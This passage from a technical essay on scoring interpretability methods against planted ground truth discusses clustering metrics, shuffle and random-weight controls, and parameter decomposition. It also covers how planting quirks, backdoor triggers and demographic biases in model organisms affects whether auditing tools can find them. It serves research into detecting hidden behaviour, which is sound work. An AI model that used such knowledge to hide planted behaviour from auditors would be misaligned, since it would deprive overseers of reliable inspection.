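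The guarantee can fail when the sizes in a model are based on the data but vary between draws. Suppose each of the 100 prompts is independently labeled "triggered" with probability 0.1. One draw may have 7 triggered prompts and another 12, and the formula gives a different expected value for each.

Lippitt and colleagues construct an extreme case with a toy index, u², where u is the number of items in one group. With ten triggered prompts the index is 100. Random draws also average ten triggered prompts, but their squares average 109, because large counts raise the average more than small ones lower it. The observed index is therefore below its expected value, and the adjusted score is

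−u / (N² + (N − 1)u)

when u is below N, and 0 by convention when u equals N. It can never be positive, so its average is below zero whenever the data contain both labels. For ten prompts in 100, the score is only −0.0009, and u² ignores the method's answer entirely, so nobody would use it to compare groupings. The example proves that a new model of chance needs its own check, but not that ARI would go badly wrong under one.

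### Choosing the best of several answers

A score can average zero for every kind of random answer and still favour one kind when a researcher keeps the best of several. In *p-value Adjustment for Monotonous, Unbiased, and Fast Clustering Comparison*, Klede, Altstidl and colleagues (2023) generated random partitions of 500 items into 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 or 22 groups. They compared these with a fixed reference of ten equal groups, recorded which number of groups had the best score, and repeated this 5,000 times. With a fair score, each number would come out best one sixth of the time. With both ARI and AMI, some numbers came out best more often than others. The FastAMI paper by Klede and colleagues reports that AMI favours more groups.

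The cause is the spread of the scores. For 500 items in groups of equal size, the usual large-sample approximation gives AMI a standard deviation of roughly 0.003 with two random groups and 0.008 with 22. Both average zero, but the wider distribution produces more scores high enough to rank first in a comparison. The difference is tiny here, but it matters more with few items and many groups, or when a researcher tries many settings and all the answers are poor.

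Romano, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Standardized Mutual Information for Clustering Comparisons*, proposed dividing by the spread:

SMI = (MI − E(MI)) / (standard deviation of MI over shuffles)

The FastAMI paper repeats the advice to use SMI when comparing more than three answers and when N/(rc) is below 5, where N is the number of items grouped and r and c are the numbers of planted and recovered groups. With 100 neurons in ten planted and ten recovered groups, N/(rc) is 1, so the advice would apply to many small interpretability tests.

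SMI can fall when an answer moves closer to the reference, and the number of steps needed to calculate it exactly grows with the cube of N. Klede and colleagues therefore replace it with a p-value score, the share of shuffles that agree with the reference less well than the actual answer does (ties count half). They prove that this score does not favour any particular number of groups. The version based on the Rand index always rises when an answer improves by correctly splitting or merging groups, but the version based on mutual information may not. Researchers can estimate both versions by sampling shuffles.

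In the backdoor example, a random shuffle would match method B's result about once in 17 trillion tries and method C's about three times in a million. Every shuffle ties with method A's result. Ranking the methods by these odds puts B first, C second and A last, which is the auditor's order.

But the p-value score doesn't measure how useful an answer is. Fifty pure piles of two prompts would arise by chance once in about eight million shuffles, so they also beat method C, although they would hardly help an auditor. Significance also grows with the number of prompts. C's mutual information is 26 standard deviations above chance, and with 1,000 prompts in the same proportions it would be more than 150 above, though C would still miss half of the triggers. *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (2019) warns that a corrected index can be rescaled in many ways whose differences are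 hard to grasp intuitively. Here, dividing by the distance to a perfect score measures how much agreement there is, and dividing by the spread measures how unlikely it is to arise by chance.

### What shuffling cannot test

Suppose 100 neurons are arranged in ten layers of ten, and each planted mechanism occupies one layer. A method that groups neurons by layer gets an ARI of 1, and no realistic number of shuffles would produce a score that high. By every formula above, the method is a complete success. But it would return the same groups for a network with random weights, because it doesn't use anything the network learned.

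To find this out, the researcher has to run the whole method on a control that lacks the planted mechanism. An untrained network with the same architecture is the obvious choice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract features even from transformers with random weights. These features can't reflect anything the transformer learned, but they might reflect regularities in its input text. For a backdoor, a closer control is a model that had the same fine-tuning without the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found false successes by using such models.

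Shuffled labels can also serve as a control. Shuffling them after a method has returned its groups only simulates the permutation model, but this is still useful for scores that have no formula for chance, such as the best F1 over many groups. Shuffling earlier tests more of the procedure. In sparse probing, for instance, the researcher searches a large dictionary for the latent that best predicts a concept. Repeating the search with shuffled concept labels shows how accurate the best latent can look just because there were so many candidates.

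### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a more selective control, which leaves the language model unchanged and prevents part of the SAE from learning. They started with a toy model whose known features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation vector was the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the true values. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

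When every feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found three out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

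In 100 dimensions, the best match for each planted feature among 3,200 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 on average. A method that learned nothing could therefore have a respectable average similarity, but its directions would almost never reach a threshold of 0.8.

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate each latent, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. All versions were trained on the same 500 million tokens of text. The table gives results for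 BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, best latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test swaps latent values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. In a fourth test, one language model described what activates a latent, and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions had an average accuracy of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

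Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this is partly because they take the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder does well at probing and badly at editing, and the soft-frozen one does the reverse. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

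The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have essentially no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But a direction can reach a cosine of about 0.67 with a feature without exceeding the limit, so the decoder can still learn a good deal. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter control on directions, although its encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is what probing measures.

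The controls cast the most doubt on the editing score. It averages success in changing the target fact and success in leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and all the frozen ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for its trained counterpart.

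Korznikov and colleagues did not run the frozen versions on their toy model. That test would show directly whether a recovery score separates learned directions from random ones. The frozen decoder should fail at the 0.8 threshold. The soft-frozen version would be a poor control there, because in only 100 dimensions its directions could turn far enough to pass.

### Using a control as the zero point

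A control's score can replace the calculated average in the usual adjustment:

(score − control score) / (maximum − control score)

For sparse probing on Gemma, the trained SAE covers 44% of the distance to a perfect score when measured from a coin toss (0.5), and 9% when measured from the frozen decoder's score (0.692). The 44% includes the benefit of searching 73,728 latents for the best one, while the 9% measures the gain from training the decoder directions.

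The shuffle formula is suitable when the only question is whether the groups could match the planted ones by accident. A control run is necessary to test whether the method would have returned the same answer without the planted mechanism, whether searching many candidates produced the score, or which trained part was responsible for it. Several runs of each control are better than one, because a single run doesn't show how much the scores vary. A researcher testing a grouping method on a planted network should therefore report ARI or AMI for the trained network and for several untrained copies, scored against the same key. If the untrained copies score 0.4, then 0.45 for the trained network is a poor result, even if a shuffle would rarely reach it.

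## A parameter-decomposition test in which two scores disagree

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published an experiment by Mayner that compared ten measures of whether two small pieces of a network's weights belong to the same mechanism. Mayner scored each measure on pairs of pieces and on the groups that a clustering step built from those pairs. One measure did very well on pairs but recovered little of the grouping.

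### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition treats a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter on any given input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a network that has learned that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that doesn't involve this fact, removing the part of the weights that encodes it should not harm the output.

Researchers find such parts by training them. Each part, called a subcomponent, is a rank-1 matrix, and the subcomponents of a weight matrix must sum to that matrix. A second network predicts each subcomponent's "causal importance" on each input, from 0 (removing it does no harm) to 1 (it has to stay). Training pushes these values down while preserving the output when subcomponents with low values are partly or wholly removed. SPD, the method introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq,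 Braun and Sharkey, 2025), removes random amounts. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

Each piece lies in a single weight matrix, but a mechanism can span several. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a toy network that takes 100 features and must return x + ReLU(x) for each, with only 50 neurons split between two layers. In each of the two matrices that lead into the neurons, SPD found 100 pieces, one per feature, so each feature's mechanism consists of one piece from each layer. The matrices that lead out of the neurons gave 50 pieces, all active whichever feature was present, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard these as one large mechanism. They could group the pieces by inspection because they knew what the network computed. They write that grouping pieces in larger models would require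 a clustering algorithm.

### Ten measures of similarity

Mayner kept the decomposition methods and network designs fixed and changed only the measure of similarity that the clustering step used.

Three of the ten measures are based on coactivation, which is high when two pieces matter on the same inputs. The continuous version uses the causal importance values as they are. The two binary versions count a piece as active when its value exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 in one version and 0.01 in the other.

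Fisher cosine uses gradients to compare the pieces' effects on the network's output, ignoring when the pieces are active. Mayner had named it in advance as the main method and predicted that it would recover the mechanisms better than coactivation. Conditional Fisher and Hellinger are related measures. Full K-FAC, an approximation first developed to speed up network training, combines gradients with information about each layer's inputs. The tangent-field measure also uses gradients. The remaining two methods are controls: one shuffles the similarities, and the other, identity-G, discards the direction of each piece's effect.

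The test used 20 published decompositions of toy networks. Fifteen came from SPD (five each for networks of one, two and three layers) and five from VPD (all for two-layer networks). Mayner derived the correct labels from the networks' parameters, so they are less certain than planted labels would be. Pieces in the input matrices of different layers have the same label if they serve the same feature.

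The main score was ARI, with the clustering step given the true number of groups. Mayner also computed a pair-discrimination AUC, which needs no clustering. It is the AUROC over pairs of pieces, where pairs from the same mechanism count as positives.

| Similarity measure | ARI, true number of groups | Pair AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous coactivation | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Binary coactivation, threshold 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
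| Binary coactivation, threshold 0.01 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Tangent-field | 0.211 | 0.870 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.096 | 0.658 |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 | 0.501 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |
| Hellinger | −0.014 | 0.711 |
| Identity-G control | −0.021 | 0.449 |

Mayner's prediction failed on both scores. Fisher cosine's ARI was negative for all four kinds of network, so it grouped the pieces no better than chance, while continuous coactivation's mean ARI was at least 0.97 for each kind. Fisher cosine's AUC was below 0.5, which means pairs from different mechanisms tended to score as slightly more similar than pairs from the same mechanism.

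The two scores also disagree for several other measures. Hellinger separates pairs much better than Fisher cosine does, yet both have an ARI of about zero. Full K-FAC's AUC is only 0.055 lower than continuous coactivation's, but its ARI is 0.744 lower.

### How a good pairwise signal gets lost

An invented example shows how clustering can give a poor result even when the similarities are good. Suppose a network has three mechanisms of four pieces each, which makes 18 pairs within mechanisms and 48 pairs between them. Pairs within a mechanism have a similarity of 0.8, except that one piece of the third mechanism has a similarity of 0.7 with its three partners. Pairs from different mechanisms have a similarity of 0.1, except that one piece of the first mechanism and one piece of the second have a similarity of 0.9. That is the only one of the 48 pairs between mechanisms that ranks above the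 pairs within them, so the AUC is 47/48, or 0.979.

Single linkage, a simple clustering algorithm, repeatedly joins the two groups that contain the most similar pair of pieces. It joins the one misleading pair first, and the rest of the first two mechanisms then join the same group. When three groups are left, they contain eight, three and one pieces, and ARI is 0.41. Average linkage, which compares groups by the average similarity of their pieces, also joins that pair first but puts only one piece in the wrong group. It returns groups of five, three and four, and ARI is 0.74. The similarities and the AUC are the same in both cases.

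Researchers who match records about the same person or business face the same problem. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) reports that following every link between records raised the pairwise F1 score from 0.321 to 0.885 on a data set with very reliable links. Where false links were common, the same step chained unrelated records into huge clusters. The paper proposes comparing a few representative records from each cluster before merging them. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) describes a method that evaluates each link using the links around it. This method found many more true matches than keeping every link above a threshold, with slightly better precision.

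False pairs can also far outnumber true ones, as false edges do in circuits. Suppose a two-layer network has 100 mechanisms, each made of one piece from each layer. Its 200 pieces form 19,900 pairs, of which only 100 belong together. With an AUC of 0.94, about 1,190 false pairs would rank above each true one on average. With an AUC of 0.99, the average would still be 198, while a clustering algorithm needs only 100 correct merges to recover every mechanism. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) describes the same problem in matching records.

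Of Mayner's two scores, AUC shows whether a similarity measure contains information about the mechanisms, and ARI shows whether that measure and the clustering step together recovered them. K-FAC's low ARI is a good reason not to use its groups, but it is weak evidence that its similarities contain no information about the mechanisms, because another clustering algorithm might do better with the same similarities.

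K-FAC's average also combines very different results for the two decomposition methods. Its ARI was 0.80 on the VPD decompositions, which implies an average of only about 0.06 on the SPD ones. The gap may not be due to VPD itself, because Mayner scored different parts of the networks in the two cases. He scored only the input matrices of the VPD decompositions, because their output matrices failed a quality check, but scored all the matrices of the SPD decompositions.

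That could matter a great deal if the labels follow Bushnaq and colleagues' account of the output pieces. In a two-layer SPD decomposition, the single large output mechanism would then supply 1,225 of the 1,325 pairs of pieces that belong together. An answer that recovered only this mechanism and left all 200 input pieces ungrouped would have an ARI of 0.96, despite missing all 100 mechanisms that cross layers. Scoring the input and output matrices separately would show which part K-FAC gets wrong.

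### The true number of groups and the sweep

The test gave the clustering step the true number of groups, so Fisher cosine's score of about zero can't be due to a wrong count. The same setting makes a measure that works look better than it is.

Mayner therefore repeated the comparison over a range of group numbers for each decomposition. Continuous coactivation had a higher ARI than Fisher cosine in 99.6% of these comparisons, but its average lead fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The shuffled control's ARI should average about zero at any number of groups. Relative to that control, continuous coactivation averaged about 0.47 over the sweep and full K-FAC about 0.18, so the gap between them shrank from 0.74 to 0.29.

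Much of this drop is unavoidable. If a method correctly joined the 100 pairs in the two-layer example and then had to keep merging until 50 groups of four remained, its ARI would fall to 0.50. The average over a sweep depends on how many such settings the researcher includes, so 0.47 means little by itself. Comparing the measures is more informative, because all of them were tested at the same numbers of groups.

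A sweep over the number of groups can also reveal a signal that is missed by scoring only at the true number. In the example with 12 pieces, single linkage scores 0.41 with the correct three groups but 0.52 with two, because the piece it had left out joins its partners. K-FAC shows little sign of this, as it beat continuous coactivation in only 0.9% of the comparisons. The binary version with the 0.01 threshold had an ARI 0.23 lower than the continuous version at the true number, yet it did better in 46.5% of the comparisons over the sweep. A researcher who has to guess the number of groups therefore has less reason to prefer the continuous version than the first table suggests.

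### Planted decompositions that reverse the order

Mayner ran a second test on 27 decompositions with groupings known by construction. Fisher cosine had an ARI of 0.361 and full K-FAC 0.314, while binary and continuous coactivation both scored about zero.

Mayner does not count this as a success for Fisher cosine. Before the main comparison, the plan had required a coactivation measure to reach a pair AUC of at least 0.60 to count as a working baseline. On the planted decompositions, binary coactivation reached only 0.474, and the continuous version also fell below 0.60. So Fisher cosine had beaten a measure that carried no information about the groups, in decompositions all built by one method.

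The rule fairly tests the original prediction that Fisher cosine would outperform coactivation where coactivation works. It is less helpful to someone choosing a method, because a measure that succeeds where coactivation fails would be useful. Checking the 0.60 minimum requires the correct labels, so a researcher with an ordinary model could not tell whether coactivation was working or failing. The answer key is also more certain in the second test.

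A set of constructed cases helps explain the reversal. Suppose two mechanisms respond to unrelated triggers but have the same effect on the output. Fisher cosine compares effects, so it cannot tell them apart, but coactivation can, based on when each is active. In cases like this, binary coactivation's ARI was 0.484 higher than Fisher cosine's. The lead fell to 0.221 when the triggers had a correlation of 0.5, because the mechanisms were often active together. Over the whole set, which also included mechanisms with different effects, Fisher cosine was ahead by 0.161, but the 95% interval ran from −0.026 to 0.336.

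The toy networks in the main test are unusually well suited to grouping pieces by coactivation. Each feature has its own mechanism, and a piece of an input matrix matters when its feature is present, so pieces that serve the same feature are active on the same inputs. The near-perfect ARI shows that the decompositions captured this pattern. We can infer less from it about networks in which separate mechanisms are regularly active on the same inputs.

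### A language model without labels

The last test used the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD had split the model's 24 weight matrices into pieces, of which about 10,000 are ever active and an average of 205 are active at each position in a text. Nobody knows the correct grouping of these pieces, so ARI and pair AUC could not be computed.

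Mayner had planned to keep the documents used for tuning separate from those used for testing, but the text didn't mark where documents began and ended, so the original question went unanswered. Before computing any test results, Mayner wrote a new plan to test whether clusters based on K-FAC or the tangent field describe the model more compactly than clusters based on coactivation. The test keeps some clusters, removes the rest, and measures how much the model's predictions change as the total rank of the kept clusters varies. A smaller area under the curve of prediction change against rank is better. Mayner used validation data to choose 1,024 clusters and kept that number for all the measures.

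Coactivation did best on the language model, with the smallest area. The area was larger by 0.0109 for K-FAC, 0.0129 for the tangent field and 0.0113 for Fisher cosine, with intervals well clear of zero. Identity-G, the control that discards direction, was worse than coactivation by only 0.0070, so it did better than all three, even though it had the lowest ARI of the ten on the toy networks. The best measure on the toy networks was also the best on the language model, but the toy results would have misled anyone choosing among the others.

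Mayner also tested two behaviours, closing brackets and choosing the right possessive pronoun. In the pronoun test, the model should continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Removing the clusters selected with coactivation reduced the probability of "her" by a factor of about 1.5 million, while removing the K-FAC or tangent-field clusters reduced it by a factor of only five or six. Running the model with only the coactivation clusters restored 99.9% of the behaviour, while running it with only the K-FAC or tangent-field clusters restored almost none.

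Removing the coactivation clusters also did more damage to the model's performance on unrelated text. Any selection containing more of the pieces the model needs would score higher on both counts, so these results are weaker evidence than the compression test, which compares clusters at equal rank. Even the compression test somewhat favours coactivation, because causal importance predicts which pieces the model can do without, and the test removes pieces.

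### Letting the description length decide

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also groups pieces by coactivation, but its algorithm chooses the number of groups. It selects the grouping with the lowest cost,

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is active, and rᵢ is how many pieces it contains. A group is active whenever at least one of its pieces is. Each time that happens, a description of the computation has to name the group, which takes log₂ k bits, and show its contents, which costs α for each piece.

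When k is large, merging two pieces saves log₂ k bits every time both are active, because one name then covers the two. It costs α every time only one is active, because the description has to show the other as well. If the pieces are equally common, and c is the share of one piece's active inputs on which the other is active too, merging pays when

α < [c / (1 − c)] × (log₂ k) / 2

With 10,000 groups, any two such pieces should merge if they coincide more than 13% of the time at α = 1, or more than 60% of the time at α = 10.

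The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and merges groups until one is left, then returns to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective. At each step it usually picks at random from the five or so merges that give the lowest objective, because always taking the best one could trap it in a poor grouping.

Bushnaq et al. did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the clusters because most single pieces were already easy to interpret. They also note that the algorithm compares activity only at the same position in a text, so it could miss an attention mechanism in which one piece acts on an earlier word and its partner on a later one. By default, a piece counts as active when its causal importance exceeds 0.01, the threshold that gave Mayner an ARI of 0.761 instead of 0.976. Mayner's clustering step was given the number of groups, so the drop in ARI may not carry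 over, but a threshold of 0.1 would be worth trying.

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, replaces counts of joint activity with the Pearson correlation between the pieces' importance scores. It uses these correlations as link weights in a network of pieces, then applies spectral clustering to look for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The method recovered the known circuits of synthetic models. In small language models, it found clusters that span layers and seem to handle things like verb tense. The paper presents these clusters as hypotheses for later causal tests.

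Correlation corrects for pieces that are often active together only because each is common. Two unrelated pieces that each matter on half of all inputs will both matter on a quarter of them, but their correlation is zero. However, correlation is undefined for two pieces whose importance never changes. The output pieces of Bushnaq and colleagues' toy networks come close to this, since all 50 are active whichever feature is present. The description-length rule would merge these pieces at once, because c is 1.

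## Whether the planted mechanism is the right answer

Scoring interpretability methods against planted ground truth assumes that the planted mechanism is the correct answer, and that a method that does well on the test model will also do well on models that weren't built for testing.

### A small network with two answer keys

The toy model of compressed computation is the one-layer version of the network that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. It must return x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. The features range from −1 to 1, and most are zero on any given input. A fixed random matrix embeds them in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. An input matrix maps the residual stream to the neurons, and an output matrix maps the neurons' outputs back. As with the toy model of superposition, researchers had to infer the ground-truth mechanism from the trained weights, and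 they have given two accounts of it.

Both accounts divide the input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each feature, but they differ on the output matrix. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* also divides it into 100 pieces, each belonging to the same mechanism as one of the input pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues, all three of whom worked on the earlier paper, now think that was a mistake and treat the whole output matrix as one mechanism made of 50 pieces.

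The earlier account had some experimental support. Removing half of the components at random, but sparing those for the features present, usually changed the output little. The error rose sharply when the components for those features were removed. However, some components also did part of the computation for a second feature. Bushnaq and colleagues take this to mean that the division was wrong, and attribute it to a poor choice of the number of components allowed to be active at once. Their own division doesn't have this problem and reproduces the original weights more closely.

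Geometry also gives a reason to treat the two matrices differently. The 100 features produce 100 patterns of activity across only 50 neurons, so the patterns cannot all be at right angles to each other. An output piece that responds to one feature's pattern will therefore respond somewhat to others, and removing that piece will disturb those other features too. The input matrix reads the features from the 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which has enough dimensions for them to be nearly at right angles.

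The choice between these accounts can reverse a ranking. Suppose a decomposition has 100 input pieces and 100 output pieces. One method pairs each output piece with the input piece for the same feature. Another puts all the output pieces in one group and leaves each input piece on its own.

| Method's answer | ARI if each feature has its own output mechanism | ARI if there is one output mechanism |
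|---|---|---|
| Each output piece paired with its input piece | 1.000 | −0.010 |
| All output pieces in one group | −0.010 | 1.000 |

No pair of pieces is grouped together in both answers. Their NMI is still 0.61 because both contain many small groups, while their AMI is −0.13. Whichever answer key was right, a researcher who used NMI might conclude that the losing method had recovered much of the structure.

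The dispute also affects how to interpret continuous coactivation's perfect ARI on one-layer networks in Mayner's test. No input piece in these networks has a partner in another layer, so if the labels follow Bushnaq and colleagues, coactivation only had to group the output pieces, which are active on almost every input.

Bushnaq and colleagues have the better case, but their answer key depends on how heavily their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition, penalizes active pieces. With a higher penalty, the method also splits the output matrix into roughly one piece per feature. They reject that result because the pieces' importance falls far below 1 and the decomposition reproduces the network's outputs poorly. Those are good reasons that don't depend on knowing the answer. But because they obtained the key by running the method, it can't serve as an independent test of that method.

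### What the network had learned

Researchers chose this network because it seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) argues that it probably does something else.

A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average error of 0.0833 per feature, because half of the features would have an average error of 1/6 and the other half would have none. The trained network has a lower error than this on sparse inputs, which looked like evidence that it was using its neurons for more than 50 functions.

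Bhagat and colleagues trace the advantage to the random matrix. Its 100 directions are not exactly at right angles, so when the network reads a feature back out of the residual stream, it also picks up a little of the others. The neurons can reduce the total error by correcting this leakage. The layer is in effect learning

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they made M larger, the error fell, up to a point. A network trained with M and then fine-tuned without it went straight back to the simple solution's error, so M had not merely helped training to find a better solution.

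The neurons mostly read and write along about 50 directions that M favours. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M alone, which also beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained network. They say they have not fully worked out how the trained network operates, so a network that other researchers use as ground truth still lacks a complete explanation.

Their result is consistent with the 100 labels for the input matrix, but it shows that the labels contain little information about what the network learned. If only one feature is present, only the weights that read that feature can affect the neurons, whatever the network has learned. An untrained copy should therefore have the same 100 input mechanisms, provided that its weights affect the output. A method that finds these mechanisms has identified which weights each input uses, but may not have found anything that training produced.

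Researchers still use the model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the part that handles three chosen inputs, and recovers exactly three mechanisms in about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition. It tests against the input matrix, where the two accounts agree. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the test leaves out the part of the network where methods are most likely to differ.

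A better answer key may come from changing how the network is trained. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) raises each error to the fourth power instead of squaring it, which penalizes large errors on a few features more heavily. The paper describes the resulting network with a three-parameter family of codes. As a check, it replaces the learned weights with hand-designed codes from that family, and the error is only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high. Building a working network from the proposed mechanism supports an answer key more strongly than finding parts of the trained network that look right.

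### The same quirk, trained in different ways

Researchers who plant a quirk in a language model usually know the right answer because they wrote it, but they still need to establish whether the model is typical. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same quirks in many ways and checking how easily interpretability methods could find them.

Besides the submarine quirk, the planted quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food. The 61 models were trained from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, with seven techniques. Six of these add the quirk to a finished model, using conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeats a stage of the model's original training after adding the quirk to that stage's data. This is closer to how a model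 might pick up an unwanted behavior by accident.

They also made 96 distilled models. To distil a quirk, they collected answers from a model that already had the quirk or was instructed to imitate it, then trained a fresh model on those answers. The teacher and student always came from different base models.

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the models showed each quirk about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the directly trained versions of a quirk showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers also asked another language model to guess the quirk from ordinary outputs. It did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left that group out of the main results.

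They then ran four interpretability methods. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering takes the average difference between the quirky model's activations and the original's and adds it while the model writes, which can make the quirk appear in unrelated text. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activation differences into words. The table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk.

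| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all techniques | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on sample conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on preferred and rejected answers | 5.6% |

A researcher who tested activation oracles on only one kind of model could have found them fairly reliable or nearly useless, depending on the kind. Distillation lowered their average accuracy for every quirk and both base models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that leaves a visible mark on the activations. A distilled model learns from answers in its teacher's normal style, so it may not acquire that mark.

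The other choices had less predictable effects. Mixing in unrelated data, which is supposed to make a quirk harder to find, clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Replacing the submarine data with synthetic data made the quirk harder to find. The order of the training techniques from easiest to hardest also changed with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method.

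Random variation in training probably does not explain these differences. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models on the same data in two other orders, and most results hardly changed. However, every method scored low on the cake quirk, so the scores had little room to vary.

The study gives stronger evidence that the training recipe affects interpretability methods' scores than that it affects their ranking. The four methods are scored on different scales, so their scores don't directly show which method found more quirks. If integrated training made every method do worse by a similar amount, a researcher could still use the easier models to choose between methods. There are signs that the effect differs between methods. Integrated training gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for oracles and steering in every group, but not for the logit lens on the Italian food quirk.

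### Checking whether a model organism is realistic

Wang and colleagues propose checking three things before using a model organism to test interpretability methods. The organism should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the general abilities of the model it came from. Its outputs and activations should also look natural on ordinary prompts.

They measure general knowledge and chat quality with standard benchmarks. To test whether the model's written reasoning is natural, they have another language model try to distinguish it from the original model's reasoning, which should be possible no more often than by chance. They also translate the average difference between the two models' activations into words and count how many are relevant to the planted behaviour. Ideally, none are. They rescale the measures of ability and naturalness so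 that 1 means indistinguishable from the original model.

Some published organisms do poorly on these checks. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the Pando models, which follow planted decision trees, and found that they retained 86% of the original model's chat quality and 47% of the naturalness of its reasoning. The Pando models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reason even when asked for one. An auditor's failure to get an explanation from that model would reflect its training more than the difficulty of discovering its rule.

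Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with the same rules, using preferred and rejected answers. General knowledge and chat quality both improved significantly, and the logit lens tended to become more useful on the models that improved most on these measures. Among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, quirks were easier to find with the logit lens in those with better general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and better chat quality (0.61).

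This seems to conflict with the finding that integrated training, the more realistic recipe, made quirks harder to find, but the two teams measure realism differently. Szablewski and colleagues consider how the quirk got into the model, while Wang and colleagues consider how much the finished model resembles the original. A model could be hard to read because it acquired its quirk in a natural way, or because it lost too much of its ability. The two teams also used partly different tools.

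In a new set of medical models, a behaviour was not always easier to find when the model was closer to the original. Wang and colleagues trained models to let a patient's gender, age or race bias their answers, and audited 163 of them. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the race bias in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Researchers therefore cannot use these measures to correct a score for an unrealistic organism, because the direction of the correction would depend on the behaviour.

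The measures are still useful for building better organisms. Wang and colleagues recommend training on preferred and rejected answers, avoiding general chat data, and then moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

In one model with the age bias, q could fall from 1 to 0.8 without weakening the bias. As q fell further, the bias eventually became too weak, while medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original model's. A researcher can look for the smallest q that keeps the behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that people could tune models to pass these checks without making them more realistic in other ways.

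### Whether behaviour can replace the answer key

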